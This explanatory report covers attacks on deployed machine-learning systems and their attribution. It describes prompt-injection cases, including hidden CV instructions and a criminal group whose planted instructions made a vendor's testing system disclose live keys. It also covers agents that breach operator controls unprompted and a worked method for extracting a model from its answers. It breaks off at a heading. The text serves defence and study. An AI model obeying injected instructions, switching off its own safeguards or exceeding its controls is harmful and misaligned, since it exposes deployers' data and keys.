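# Limiting the exposure of machine learning systems and attributing attacks on them

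## What can be attacked in a deployed model, and what a response involves

A machine learning system is software that learns its behaviour from examples. Its developers run a training procedure that uses those examples to adjust a large set of numbers until the outputs are good enough, rather than writing rules for spotting a forged document or answering a customer. People attack these systems to get a fraudulent claim past an automated check, make an assistant leak a company's files, or copy a model that was expensive to build. Organisations defend them in layers, and after an attack they often want to identify the person or organisation responsible, which is called attribution. Attribution is the hardest part of the work, and much of the evidence for it depends on choices somebody made long before anyone suspected an attack.

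### The parts of a deployed system

The numbers that training produces are the model's weights. A model in use also has an interface, usually some documents to consult, and often tools through which it can act. Security specialists call all the points at which an outsider can reach or influence the system its attack surface. Two organisations usually share it. The provider builds or hosts the model, and the deployer puts it to use in its own product or work, as a bank does when it runs a support chatbot on a model it rents. For a rented model the division is roughly this:

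| Part | What it is | Who usually holds it | What an outsider might do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weights | The numbers that fix the model's behaviour | Provider | Copy them |
| Training data | The examples behind the weights | Provider, and the deployer if it trains the model further | Plant false examples |
| Interface | The point where requests enter and answers leave | Provider, with the deployer's application on top | Send deceptive requests, or very many |
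| Document store | Files the application looks up while answering | Deployer | Plant misleading text |
| Tools | Functions the model can call, such as e-mail or a database | Deployer | Trick the model into misusing them |
| Keys | Secret strings that show which account a request comes from | Provider issues them, deployer keeps them | Steal and use them |

The division of responsibility depends on the hosting arrangement. With a finished product such as ChatGPT, the provider runs nearly everything, and the customer decides who may use it and what data goes in. A company that runs a model on bare rented servers is responsible for almost everything. CoSAI's *AI Shared Responsibility Framework* (2026), from an industry group called the Coalition for Secure AI, divides responsibility layer by layer, on the principle that each component should have exactly one accountable party. This principle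 is hard to apply in practice, and the framework's own matrix marks the customer's role as "shared" in four of the five layers for a fully managed application.

When something goes wrong, neither party can see the whole system. The bank can read its document store and its customers' sign-in records, but not the model's weights or training data. The provider has those and a log of requests, but every request from the chatbot arrives under the bank's account, so the provider may not know which customer typed it.

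### The main attacks

*Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), a taxonomy from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), is the usual reference for vocabulary. It includes four of the five attacks below. The fifth, theft of credentials, is ordinary computer crime, which the taxonomy leaves to conventional security.

Evasion means altering an input so that the model misjudges it. The Belfer Center's *Attacking Artificial Intelligence* opens with an example in which a few pieces of tape on a stop sign can make a self-driving car's vision system read it as a green light. Fraudsters have tried cruder versions. Vassilev and colleagues report that the identity-checking service ID.me found more than 80,000 attempts to fool its checks in the second half of 2020, by people who wore masks or presented deepfakes or pictures of somebody else to claim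 unemployment benefits.

Poisoning means planting data in a model's training set or document store to change its behaviour. A spammer who adds enough doctored messages to a filter's training data can make the filter let the spammer's own mail through. In a backdoor attack, which is one type of poisoning, the model works normally until a particular pattern appears in the input, so the attacker needs access to the system both during training and in use.

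Prompt injection means hiding instructions in text that a language model reads, so that the model follows them. A job applicant might write "rank this candidate first" in white letters on a CV that a recruiter's assistant will summarise. The attack works because language models receive instructions and the material to be worked on through the same channel. Vassilev and colleagues compare this weakness to the flaw behind SQL injection, a decades-old attack on databases.

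Extraction means copying a model's parameters or abilities by querying it and using the answers. For example, a rival might ask a chatbot a vast number of questions and train its own model on the replies. Training one model on another's outputs is also a standard engineering method called distillation. It becomes extraction when someone does it covertly and against the provider's terms. The copy doesn't have to be exact, since a different model that performs about as well is enough for most purposes.

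Stealing credentials requires no knowledge of machine learning. An attacker who finds a deployer's key in a public code repository can send requests that the provider logs and bills under the deployer's name.

Attackers can combine these attacks. Researchers got past the e-mail filter of the security company Proofpoint by training an imitation of its model and then studying the imitation to learn what would fool the original. Sources also label attacks differently. The law firm Mayer Brown, in *Responding to AI Incidents*, classes prompt injection as evasion, while NIST treats them as separate categories, so counts of "evasion attacks" from different sources may not be comparable. NIST (2026) is revising the vocabulary in a draft successor to the taxonomy, which focuses on AI agents (models that carry out tasks by calling tools) and is open for comment until 18 December 2026.

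*Beyond Predictable Paths* (Pustozerova, Bagdasarian and colleagues, 2026) reports that few of these attacks have been documented outside the laboratory, and that attackers overwhelmingly prefer phishing, stolen credentials and compromised suppliers to techniques tuned against a particular model. The paper relies on studies from 2023 and 2024, so the balance may have changed since. Vassilev and colleagues describe a case consistent with this preference. Researchers looked at 4,600 samples that a commercial detector of phishing pages had marked as uncertain, and found 100 in which attackers had disguised the page. The attackers had cropped, masked or blurred the images, without using mathematical optimisation.

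### How they differ from ordinary break-ins

In a conventional data breach, someone enters a system without permission, and investigators ask who accessed what and when. The lawyer Michael Gold (2026), in *A new day has dawned*, argues that attacks on models complicate this routine in several ways. The attacker may use the interface as its designers intended. Someone who copies a model by querying it may hold a valid account, pay the normal price and send queries that an honest customer might send, so only their volume and pattern reveal the copying. Evasion can be even harder to notice because, according to Vassilev and colleagues, recent methods for attackers who see only a model's answers typically need fewer than 1,000 queries, which would hardly stand out in a busy service's traffic.

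Damage can also be hard to see. Poisoned data may take effect weeks or months after the attacker planted it, and the only symptom may then be a statistical shift in the outputs that looks much like the normal drift of an ageing model. Gold describes a credit-scoring model that poisoning has made inaccurate for one demographic group. No files have been stolen, and any single refusal may look reasonable, so investigators have to compare whole distributions of decisions, or compare the suspect model with an earlier version, to show that something happened.

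The contrast is strongest for extraction and poisoning. It is weaker for a stolen key, which leaves the kind of log entries investigators have always used, and for a prompt injection, which leaves the injected text if somebody kept it.

*Adversarial Machine Learning and Cybersecurity* (Musser, Spring and colleagues, 2023), which reports on a July 2022 workshop of security specialists and lawyers, describes two further difficulties. First, it is often unclear what counts as an attack. Ordinary sunglasses make face recognition less reliable, as do glasses specially printed to defeat it. Second, vulnerabilities are harder to repair than in ordinary software, because they arise from the interaction between the training data and the training algorithm. Removing one may mean retraining the model, at considerable cost and with some loss of accuracy on ordinary inputs, so organisations may knowingly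 leave a vulnerable system online. Two years later, Vassilev and colleagues still described most defences as empirical, meaning that developers adopt them because they appear to work, without proof that they will continue to.

### The layers, and what each hands on

No single defence is reliable on its own, so organisations combine several. They restrict who can access the model, what it can access, and what its answers reveal. They also watch for attacks, contain those that succeed, trace the cause, try to attribute the attack, and then respond to whoever they believe is responsible.

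Each layer of defence produces evidence that the next can use. Identity checks at sign-up are meant to keep bad customers out, but they also record a name, telephone number and payment card, which months later may be the only link between an account and a person. If a provider caps requests or withholds the model's confidence scores, someone determined to copy the model has to send more queries or open more accounts, and detection can pick up that extra activity. Vassilev and colleagues warn that motivated and well-resourced attackers can get round both query limits and detection, which is a reason to have further layers behind them.

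Detection produces a list of suspicious accounts, requests and times. The people who contain the attack use that list to decide what to block, such as a key or an agent's access to its tools. But the quickest way to stop the harm may destroy evidence or alert the attacker. The telemetry they save (the records a system keeps of requests, answers, accounts and actions) limits what later investigation can find. Those who trace the cause search it for the input, document or training record that produced a harmful output, and those who attribute the attack combine that finding with the account records. The response can then range from closing an account to a lawsuit or government sanctions, and the heavier measures require more certainty about who the attacker is.

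Weakness in an early layer is hard to make up for later. A provider that accepted a throwaway e-mail address cannot use it to identify the user. Pustozerova and colleagues point out that the EU's AI Act requires organisations to keep logs for at least six months, and that this minimum may expire before anyone notices a slow attack. The later layers are also the least developed. The July 2026 research agenda *AI Security Priorities* lists model theft, attacks on model integrity and manipulated inputs among the incidents that "lack clear detection, attribution, or remediation pathways".

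### Cause, accounts and controller

In CoSAI's worked example, an attacker uses prompt injection to make a customer-facing chatbot expose personal data from a connected database. CoSAI holds the model's maker responsible for the model's susceptibility, the cloud platform for keeping customers' systems apart, the application's developer for the access controls that should have kept the chatbot away from the data, and the deployer for having decided what the chatbot could access. This division establishes who must fix what, but it doesn't identify the attacker. To do that, an investigator has to answer three separate questions, which accounts of such incidents often treat as one.

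Tracing means finding what caused an output. For example, the bank's engineers might find hidden instructions in a complaint that a customer uploaded. How far tracing can go depends on access. An investigator with white-box access can examine the model's internals and training data. Grey-box access covers the deployment's logs and settings, and black-box access covers only inputs and outputs. Machine learning papers often call this work "attribution" too, which is unfortunate because tracing identifies a text but not its author, and anyone can paste in an injection that somebody else wrote.

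A response involves working out which accounts belong together. The complaint came from one account, but perhaps eleven others tested similar wording in the same week and paid with the same card. Such overlaps can be strong evidence that the accounts are connected, but they may still mislead investigators about how many people are involved. Some accounts belong to proxy services, which are resellers that pass their customers' requests to a model through their own accounts. A cluster of these accounts can carry the traffic of many unrelated users.

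Whoever controls them is the operator, whether or not anyone knows the operator's name. To name the operator, investigators generally need something from outside the model's own logs, such as payment records, a mistake by the operator or help from another company. Even then, the name may be that of an employee, and investigators must still show that the employer knew. The model-copying accusations of 2026 have publicly tested this step.

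### What counts as an incident

The term "AI incident" has no settled definition. The Future Society's (2026) report on the 2025 Athens Roundtable, a meeting on preparing for serious AI incidents, called the definitions in use "inconsistent and unclear". The OECD and the EU's AI Act define an incident by harm to people, property, infrastructure or rights, whatever the cause, while security specialists define it by a breach of confidentiality, integrity or availability, whether or not anyone has yet been harmed.

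*AI Incident Management* (Raunak and Cihon, 2026), presented at a NIST workshop in May 2026, proposes separating AI cybersecurity incidents from "AI-induced incidents", which cover harm from misuse or malfunction. Its working definition of an AI cybersecurity incident is an event that, without lawful authority, actually or imminently endangers the confidentiality, integrity or availability of an AI system, of other systems that it enables or creates, or of the information stored on them. The distinction is sensible, but extraction can fall into either category. The paper's examples put model theft in the first and distillation to produce an uncensored version of a model in the second, although the queries might look identical in the provider's logs. It is also debatable whether a paying customer who breaks the terms of service acts "without lawful authority".

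In October 2026 the US agencies NIST, NSA and CISA defined a further category, "SI control incidents", in *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response*. In such an incident, an agent takes significant actions that breach its operator's controls, and neither the operator nor an adversary directed it to. SI stands for super intelligence, the term that now replaces AI in these agencies' documents.

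As Mayer Brown notes, these labels determine which team takes charge, which plan it follows and whether the law requires a report. Yet responders will often have to choose a label, and act on it, before they know whether there was an attacker. If an agent copies files it should not have touched, that is an attack if it was following a hidden instruction, but a control incident if no one told it to. In-Q-Tel (2026), an investment firm that serves US intelligence agencies, warns that finding the cause of a failure in an AI system can take weeks.

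## Restricting who and what can reach the model

Access controls are the outermost layer of defence. Some apply to machines and files, and determine which computers can send requests to a model, which key a request must include, where the weights are stored and what an agent's tools can access. Providers also restrict which people can use their models by checking identities, refusing customers in certain countries and reserving their strongest models for vetted users.

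Much of the technical advice predates today's models. In 2024, seven agencies from five countries, including the NSA, published *Deploying AI Systems Securely* for organisations that host somebody else's model. It called for a login on exposed interfaces, firewalls that admit only approved traffic, and isolated storage for weights. *Baseline Security Controls*, from the US research institute RAND, recommends similar measures and adds limits on what a language model may reach inside the company's own network.

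### Keeping model servers off the open internet

A company that doesn't want to rent a model can download one with public weights and run it on its own hardware. To do this, it needs an inference server, a program that loads the weights and answers requests. Ollama, a popular inference server, by default accepts connections only from the computer it runs on. Changing one setting makes it listen on all of the computer's network addresses. Its local interface requires no login, so anyone who then finds the server can list, use or copy its models, or load new ones.

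Owners can also expose a server without noticing. Cornelißen (2026) explains in *Offene Ollama-Server tragen oft fremde Spuren* that many people run Ollama inside Docker, a tool that packages programs in isolated containers. Ollama's example command for Docker makes the port reachable from outside, and ufw, a common Linux firewall, doesn't block the traffic because Docker routes it around the firewall.

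The most recent count comes from the security company Rapid7, which scanned for open AI servers on 10 November 2026. Its researchers read the list of models on each server but sent no prompts. According to Cornelißen, they found 7,675 open Ollama servers, with Germany (1,306) ahead of China and the United States. On 4,209 of them (54.8%), the list included entries apparently left by outsiders. For example, 1,817 servers had loaded a model from a bare IP address. The download shows whoever runs that address that the server accepts commands from strangers and can connect to outside machines. Some entries from June were still there in November, so the owners had probably not looked.

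These entries are good evidence of tampering but weaker evidence of harm. On 55 servers, model names contained encoded paths to password files, cloud settings and similar targets, which shows what somebody was after, but a read-only scan couldn't establish whether they got it. Ransomfeed's *I server Ollama esposti mostrano segni di attività non autorizzate* also reports Rapid7's warning that exposure counts should leave out probable decoys, which security researchers put online to attract attackers. Owners may also face a financial risk. About 79% of the servers listed at least one model that runs in Ollama's cloud, and if the owner had signed in, a stranger could use the owner's paid account without exploiting any flaw. Rapid7 did not test how many had signed in.

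Other counts are much larger. SentinelLABS's *Silent Brothers*, a joint project with the internet-scanning company Censys, counted every Ollama host seen over 293 days, while Censys's *Ollama Drama* counted hosts on a single day. *Unveiling the Landscape of LLM Deployment in the Wild* (2025) covered 15 kinds of software for running language models. *The internet's attack surface moves at very different speeds* (Pogorelec, 2026) reports a Censys scan for 44 AI-related products, many of which connect models to other systems but do not run models themselves.

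| Source | What the scan counted | When | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cornelißen, on Rapid7's scan | Open Ollama servers | 10 November 2026 | 7,675 |
| Censys | Hosts running Ollama | One day in September 2025 | About 21,100 |
| SentinelLABS | Ollama hosts seen at least once | 293 days | 175,108 |
| *Unveiling the Landscape of LLM Deployment in the Wild* | Public services across 15 frameworks | Published May 2025 | 320,102 |
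| Pogorelec, on Censys's scan | Addresses exposing any of 44 AI products | July 2026 | 267,915 |

SentinelLABS saw 36% of the 175,108 hosts exactly once, and a core of about 23,000 produced most of the observations. That core is close in size to Censys's single-day count, so about 20,000 is a better estimate of how many Ollama servers were open at any one time. Rapid7's lower number could reflect a real decline, a stricter treatment of decoys or a different way of scanning. Censys's broad count, however, grew by 63% from October 2025 to July 2026. Censys scans the whole public IPv4 address space, and cautions in its report that exposure alone doesn't prove a system is vulnerable (Hinton, 2026, *Three In Four Exposed n8n Servers Run A Release With A Critical*). Censys sells tools for managing exposure.

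Strangers quickly find misconfigured model servers. In late October 2026, the fraud-detection company Vectoral put 14 decoys online that imitated them. *What we learned running an LLM Honeypot network* (Lenhard, 2026) reports that the decoys received their first malicious request within five hours, and 426,832 requests from 11,312 addresses over four weeks. Only about 6% of the addresses sent requests to generate anything. Roughly three quarters of the requests were for lists of models, version numbers and similar information, which suggests that most visitors were cataloguing what was available.

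An open server also makes attribution harder. SentinelLABS found that a large share of the open hosts it studied were on home and telecom networks, whose addresses other websites tend to trust. An attacker's traffic through one of these hosts appears to come from an ordinary household. Nearly half of the hosts advertised tool calling, which lets the model trigger functions in other software. An intruder could probably use some of them to do more than generate text.

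*Revisiting and Expanding the IPv6 Periphery* (2026), a study of exposed devices on the newer internet address system, advises operators to keep model servers on the local machine and to put any remote access behind a VPN or a proxy that requires a login. This blocks anonymous use, but in practice it fails because organisations forget servers that an employee rented for a test, and because some owners cannot be found and warned. SentinelLABS could not classify the networks of 16% to 19% of the hosts it studied, depending on the method.

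### Separating networks

If an attacker takes over a model server, network separation limits where the attacker can go next. RAND recommends firewalls, segmentation (dividing a network into zones with controlled crossings) and gateways, which are single points through which all requests must pass. A bank's compromised chatbot can do less damage if it can connect only to the complaints database than if it shares a network with payroll. Restricting outgoing traffic also helps. If an Ollama server can download models only from approved sources, an intruder cannot make it download one from anywhere else.

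AI applications are hard to isolate because their usefulness often comes from connecting other systems. The most widely exposed product in the Censys scan was n8n, an automation platform that companies now use to link AI agents to e-mail, file storage and databases. Pogorelec reports 113,926 exposed n8n servers, which store the credentials for the services they connect. Of those that disclosed their version, 76.1% ran a release affected by at least one critical flaw. *Companies are building with AI — and exposing new security risks* (Sabin, 2026) puts this at roughly 77,000 installations, although Censys did not establish that attackers could exploit them. An intruder in such a server may be able to use its stored credentials to reach systems that the network's designers meant to keep separate.

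Gateways have a similar weakness. LiteLLM, a widely used gateway, lets a company send requests to several AI providers through one program, which therefore holds keys for all of them. eSecurity Planet's *Wiz Finds Active LiteLLM and MCP Attacks Targeting AI Infrastructure* (2026) reports that decoys run by the cloud-security company Wiz recorded attacks on LiteLLM servers and on servers that give models access to tools, including credential theft and prompt injection. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026), in which the maker of the Claude models describes abuse it stopped between December 2025 and August 2026, says that several attackers used prompt injection against services built on LiteLLM to extract the services' production keys. A gateway is still useful because one access point is easier to protect than many, but it needs stronger protection than the systems behind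 it.

### Keys that do less and expire sooner

A stolen key lets the thief send requests at the deployer's expense. RAND advises organisations to give each application its own key, limit each key to the minimum necessary privileges, and encrypt stored keys. Security teams also rotate keys, replacing them at intervals and cancelling the old ones. A thief who steals a key can then use only one application for a limited time. Investigators can also use the log to identify which application's key leaked and therefore where to look for the break-in.

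Anthropic's report describes a case in which a stolen key remained useful for about three weeks. The thieves were suspected affiliates of ShinyHunters, a collective known for stealing companies' data and demanding money not to publish it. One French-speaking operator used ten rented Amazon servers to download 1.8 million Android apps, unpack them and search the code for passwords and keys that developers had left in it. Software tested these credentials and sent the working ones, sorted into more than 100 types, to a Telegram group.

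During several of the group's break-ins, the criminals also stole victims' AI keys from the victims' business software suppliers. They used one key for roughly three weeks to compromise a French retail chain, probe a blockchain identity platform and continue attacking a non-profit organisation they had already breached. The French-speaking operator also continued to develop an online shop for stolen payment cards, at a web address that imitated the French national police. Anthropic says the keys came from its customers' systems and the criminals never compromised its own systems.

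Anthropic lists three things a thief can do with a stolen key: sell it, use computing that someone else pays for, and hide behind the key's owner, since the provider's records link the activity to that owner. The last matters most for attribution, because an investigator who starts from the account reaches a victim first and must then find out how the key left the victim's systems.

A key that expired after a week, or that worked only from the company's own network addresses, would have been much less useful to the group. Replacing keys works only after somebody has removed the intruder, though. According to Anthropic, the criminals also created new keys inside victims' accounts so that they would still have access after the old ones were replaced. In another scheme, fake discount AI services persuaded people to install malicious software that collected their keys and login sessions. When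 a victim reset a stolen key, the software collected the new one.

A careful thief can also make the misuse hard to see. In spring 2026, a lone French-speaking activist attacking European political parties, media and think tanks wrote a program that searched public software containers for exposed keys and tested whether they worked. The program then spread requests across many keys, so the activist's traffic blended in with the owners'. The campaign ran for a month entirely on stolen keys. Giving each application its own key would probably help, since unusual requests stand out more against one application's routine traffic than against a whole company's.

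### Protecting weights and hosting centrally

Someone who steals a model's weights can run or retrain the model without querying the provider. The 2024 guidance from NSA and partner agencies recommended that organisations encrypt weights, keep them in a separate and highly restricted zone, and store the encryption keys in a tamper-resistant hardware device. It also recommended two-person control, under which no employee can reach the weights alone. Together, these measures block an outsider who has entered the ordinary office network and make theft by a single insider much harder.

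A model must be running to be useful, and each machine that answers requests needs a working copy in memory. A large provider has many such machines, so securing the stored files protects only part of the system. RAND recommends confidential computing, which uses hardware features to keep data encrypted while a processor works on it. Protecting the model file does not prevent extraction, which requires only the model's answers.

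A developer can avoid handing out copies of a model by keeping it on central servers instead of shipping it inside a phone, camera or car. This is one recommendation in PromptRiskDB's *Deployment AI Mitigations*, an online catalogue whose entries appear to come from MITRE ATLAS, a standard reference on attacks against AI systems. Anyone who owns a device containing the model can try to extract the file, and can test as many altered inputs as they like unobserved. The catalogue also suggests preparing inputs on the server, because knowing how a system crops or scales an image helps an attacker design one that fools it.

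With central hosting, the provider can also cap queries, withhold the model's reasoning, keep logs and close accounts. SentinelLABS points out that these mechanisms largely disappear once a developer publishes a model's weights, since people can then copy and retrain the model without the developer seeing it. But users of a centrally hosted model have to send their data to the provider, can't use the product without a connection, and can be cut off by the provider. A hospital may reasonably choose to run an open model on its own machines for privacy, provided it doesn't put the server on the open internet.

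### Limiting what an agent can do

Nobody has a reliable defence against prompt injection, so limiting what a deceived agent can do is important. Least privilege is the old security principle that a program should have only the permissions its task requires. Under PromptRiskDB's version for agents, a tool takes on the permissions of the agent that calls it, and an agent acting for a user never gets permissions that the user lacks. In the bank's case, a chatbot talking to one customer could look up only that customer's account, even if it tried to follow a planted instruction.

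The catalogue adds a restriction that depends on what the agent has read. Once untrusted text, such as an e-mail from a stranger, enters the conversation, the system can block automatic use of tools or require the user's confirmation. It can also require confirmation for every serious action, whatever the agent has read. According to the catalogue, approvals can slow work down, and it recommends little oversight for minor, repetitive tasks and approval from several people for the most serious ones. An attacker may then try to achieve the goal through minor actions, and people who approve requests all day may stop reading them.

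Popular software often starts with few such restrictions. *Lessons from Penetration Tests on Large-Scale Agent Systems* (2026) reports that OpenClaw, a free agent that people run on their own computers, typically has all the privileges of the person who installed it. By default, its main session runs outside any sandbox (an isolated environment that keeps a program away from the rest of the machine), and the agent can access its own code. The paper concludes that hidden instructions in a file, photo or search result could in theory make OpenClaw switch off its own security features. It attributes this weakness to the agent's power to act as the user, which is also what makes it useful. OpenClaw's first version with a control panel appeared on 5 January 2026. According to Pogorelec, Censys found two exposed panels six days later and 85,478 by 7 April. Sabin reports just over 54,000 in the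 later Censys data, so many owners seem to have closed their panels or taken them down.

The servers that offer tools to agents also need protection. Many use the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a common standard for connecting models to tools. *Exposed by Design* (2026) searched eleven sources in July 2026, including code repositories and internet scanners, and confirmed about 640 active MCP servers on the public internet. It audited 414 of them and found authentication deficiencies in 380. Some of those 380 may still restrict access, since a server that lacks the usual login standard may use another. The paper counts servers that require no credential separately. The sample is small compared with the more than 21,000 MCP-related endpoints that Censys estimated in May.

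Anthropic describes an attack in which narrower permissions would probably have greatly reduced the damage. A Russian-speaking criminal group, which had previously robbed hotel-booking and financial companies, planted instructions in material that an AI vendor's automated testing system would process. The system ran in a sandbox, but the sandbox held live keys for several AI providers, which the system disclosed. The group immediately began using the stolen keys for its own work, and in a later campaign it attacked about thirty AI companies in roughly four days with similar techniques. Test keys with a small spending limit would have been far less useful to the group.

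### Checking identities

A valid login shows only that somebody holds the right credentials. To know who that is, a provider has to ask for proof, typically an identity document. PromptRiskDB recommends that users verify their identities before they reach a production model. Anthropic applies such checks more narrowly. Its systems can require verification when it detects signs of abuse, such as unauthorised resale or use from an unsupported country, and it bans accounts that fail to comply. These checks make it more expensive to open accounts in bulk and harder for a banned customer to return under another e-mail address.

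Criminals have ways to beat such checks. The group that attacked AI vendors also ran what Anthropic calls a "fraud account factory". It rented connections that made its traffic appear to come from ordinary homes, and altered browser profiles to make each account seem to belong to a different computer. Bots filled in the sign-up forms, a commercial service solved the CAPTCHAs, and other software read the confirmation e-mails and completed the identity checks. The group stored the verified accounts for later use.

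The account factory also used real people's identities. Victims landed on a web page that imitated a verification service, and the criminals' server relayed everything between the victim and the real service. The victim therefore passed a genuine check, while the criminals captured the documents and took over the verified session. The factory targeted currency exchanges and marketplaces, but little in either method depends on the type of business. When the second method succeeds, the provider has on file the real name and passport of someone who had nothing to do with the attack, which may mislead an investigator more than a blank field would.

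### Regional bans and the proxy trade

Some providers refuse all customers in certain countries. Anthropic's list of unsupported countries includes China, Russia and Iran. A provider can't observe a customer's location directly, so it infers the country from details such as the network address, telephone number and payment card. A ban therefore stops people who use their own details, but is much less effective against those who use a proxy service, also called a transfer station, which supplies false ones.

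According to Anthropic, the operator of such a service builds up a stock of accounts using false identities and fake or stolen cards, and adds keys stolen from real companies. Each customer's request goes out through one of these accounts, so the provider sees only the account's apparent owner and location. When the provider bans an account or a key reaches its limit, the service switches to another. Some of the keys come from brokers who buy from the kind of thieves described above, so requests from a stranger in another country may be billed to a key that a developer accidentally left in a public container.

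In one campaign, which Anthropic attributes to the Chinese company Alibaba, nearly 5,000 fraudulent accounts used home internet connections, disposable e-mail addresses and virtual payment cards. When Anthropic banned the accounts, the traffic quickly moved to a second pool of accounts. According to Anthropic, some of the accounts also carried requests from other Chinese companies, so the same proxy networks evidently serve several customers. Anthropic also accuses Moonshot AI, the maker of the Kimi models, of forwarding almost 300,000 of its own customers' requests to Claude over ten days through 5,380 accounts, most of which appeared to be in Singapore and Japan.

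In a September 2026 advisory on the distillation of US models, the NSA, CISA and the FBI say that Chinese companies reach these models through cloud platforms and aggregators as well as proxy services. Aggregators, which offer many providers' models in one place, automatically obscure information about the user, so the model's provider has less to check. The agencies also describe companies that buy premium subscriptions in bulk and share them among teams of developers, and systems that switch automatically to another route when one is blocked. A ban therefore works only if every company that resells the model enforces it.

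Proxy services also mistreat their own customers. Anthropic says operators often save users' conversations without their knowledge and sell the conversations to AI companies as training material. One Russian- and Ukrainian-speaking group advertised cheap access to Claude, secretly sent its customers' requests to a different model, and installed software that stole their Anthropic logins. It then sold the logins to other proxy services.

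### Vetted access and limited release

Providers can also run vetted-access programmes, also called trusted access, which give customers who can show a legitimate need abilities that the provider withholds from everyone else. Anthropic argues for this approach in biology, citing cases in which people used Claude to study new compounds that could become either medicines or poisons. In such work, requests from an honest chemist and a dangerous one can look the same. Anthropic concludes that an automatic filter cannot both allow the benefit and prevent the harm, and that the "only safe way" to offer its most advanced biological abilities is through trusted-user programmes. It says that other developers have taken similar steps.

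A provider can go further and withhold an entire model from the public, as Anthropic does with Claude Mythos Preview and its successor, Mythos 5. As of September 2026, Anthropic had seen no attempt to distil either model, while it attributed campaigns against its publicly available models to seven Chinese companies. It also found no malicious cyber activity on Mythos. This is some evidence that limited release works, but it comes from the company that designed the restriction and covers only what that company detected. Limiting the number of users also leaves attackers fewer accounts to steal.

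Limited release makes the organisations with access more attractive targets. The criminals who tricked the vendor's testing system wanted a Claude model that Anthropic had not yet released. They tried more than a dozen routes, and all failed. Anthropic says that other groups have also sought access through AI vendors, outside evaluators and trusted-access programmes. A provider that gives a hundred partners access to a restricted model therefore depends on all of them to guard their keys, and may not know how well they do it.

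### What the restrictions cost, and the providers' reply

Much of the burden of these controls falls on honest users. Someone who passes an identity check has given another company a copy of a passport, and the relayed verification pages show that thieves want such documents. Vetted access may require more information. Anthropic says that safe access to advanced biological abilities requires details about accounts and institutions, to confirm that users are legitimate, and some data retention, to detect misuse. Some business customers have agreements under which a provider keeps none of their conversations, and Anthropic lists abuse of such agreements as one way state-linked researchers evaded its controls. A law firm or hospital with good reasons for confidentiality may therefore have to accept data retention to use the strongest abilities.

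Researchers' access depends largely on how a provider decides who is legitimate. If it relies on institutional affiliation, a chemist at a famous university should have little trouble. An independent security researcher, or a small laboratory in a country the provider knows little about, may find it harder to get access, although their work could be just as valuable. Slow approval can also put defenders at a disadvantage, since they may wait weeks for access that an attacker can get the same day by buying a stolen key.

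People in excluded countries have the least choice, because they cannot get an account even if they are honest about who they are. Some of them appear to be civilian researchers. Anthropic examined 30 days of activity linked to institutions of adversarial states and found about 35 research efforts, most of them ordinary civilian science. A student or engineer in such a country can go without, use a local or open model, or pay a proxy service that may record and sell the conversations. The same proxy services also supply criminals. A Chinese app studio used them to run more than 4,700 AI personas on dating apps, which it advertised as fully human.

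Anthropic replies that the alternatives are worse. Some of those 35 research efforts could also have served military or other harmful ends, and state-linked researchers often knew this when they evaded Anthropic's controls. A distilled model also does not inherit the original's safeguards. Anthropic found in its own experiments that such a model can help someone achieve dangerous biological or cyber capabilities even when the copied conversations contain little about those subjects. On privacy, Anthropic can point out that it asks for identification when it sees signs of abuse, and that the data it retains has exposed serious operations, which it has reported to authorities and other companies.

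This reply is stronger for vetted access than for regional bans. Few people need help designing new toxic compounds, and the possible harm is grave enough to justify some paperwork. A regional ban affects everyone in a country, whatever they want the model for, and the organisations with the most money and motivation have got round it. Anthropic counted more than 151 million exchanges between May and July 2026 in just the campaign it attributes to Alibaba. But the ban forced the operators to obtain thousands of false accounts, which costs money and gives investigators patterns to look for. Anthropic also has a commercial interest in keeping its models from Chinese AI companies, since they compete with it.

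## Limiting what the model's answers reveal

Access controls offer little protection against a paying customer who asks ordinary questions. The customer learns something about the model from every answer, and can build a copy with enough of them. Providers therefore limit how much each answer reveals and how many answers a customer can get.

### Working out a small model from three answers

Suppose a lender's model takes two inputs, x1 and x2, which stand for an applicant's income and debts on some standard scale. It returns a confidence p, between 0 and 1, that the applicant will repay. The model is logistic, which is one of the simplest kinds in wide use, and it follows this formula:

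log(p / (1 − p)) = w1x1 + w2x2 + b

The left side is the log-odds, a different way of writing the confidence. The numbers w1, w2 and b are all that training produced, so anyone who has them has the model. An outsider who knows the formula but not the numbers can find them by sending three made-up applications:

| Input (x1, x2) | Confidence returned | Log-odds | What follows |
|---|---|---|---|
| (0, 0) | 0.731 | 1 | b = 1 |
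| (1, 0) | 0.953 | 3 | w1 + b = 3, so w1 = 2 |
| (0, 1) | 0.5 | 0 | w2 + b = 0, so w2 = −1 |

The copy now gives the same answer as the original for every applicant. A logistic model with 1,000 inputs has 1,001 unknown numbers, so the same method takes 1,001 queries, which a busy service might receive in a few minutes.

Precise confidence scores can also reveal information about the training data. Many models give higher scores to examples they were trained on than to similar new ones, so an unusually high score may suggest that a particular person's record was in the training set. If a hospital trained the model on its patients' records, a record's inclusion alone could reveal that the person was a patient there.

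### Rounding, and giving only a yes or no

The lender could round its confidences to one decimal. The three answers become 0.7, 1.0 and 0.5, and the calculation fails because a confidence of 1.0 means dividing by zero. The outsider can conclude only that w1 is at least about 1.85, with no upper limit, and that w2 lies between −1.30 and −0.42.

An outsider can overcome the rounding by finding where the rounded answer changes. With x2 held at 0, the answer switches from 0.7 to 0.8 when x1 reaches about 0.049, and from 0.8 to 0.9 at about 0.367. The true confidence at those points must be 0.75 and 0.85, whose log-odds are 1.099 and 1.735. Dividing the difference in log-odds (0.636) by the difference in x1 (0.318) gives w1 = 2 again. The outsider can find each switching point by repeatedly halving the interval that contains it, and about ten queries narrow an interval of length 1 to a thousandth.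 Rounding therefore raises the number of queries needed from three to a few dozen.

The lender could go further and return only "approve" or "refuse", approving whenever p is at least 0.5. The outsider can still search for the point where the decision flips. At x1 = 0 it flips when x2 passes 1, and at x1 = 1 it flips when x2 passes 3. The line through those two points separates every approval from every refusal. If the outsider starts with an interval of length 8, finding each point takes about 13 queries, for a total of about 26.

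Labels alone never reveal how confident the model is. A model with w1 = 4, w2 = −2 and b = 2 makes exactly the same decisions as the original but with more extreme confidences, so an outsider can't tell the two apart from any number of yes-or-no answers. This protects a lender that wants to keep secret how it prices risk, but it doesn't help if a rival only wants to approve the same people. The search also requires inputs that the outsider can adjust finely, so it works less well when the inputs are answers to yes-or-no questions.

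### From small models to language models

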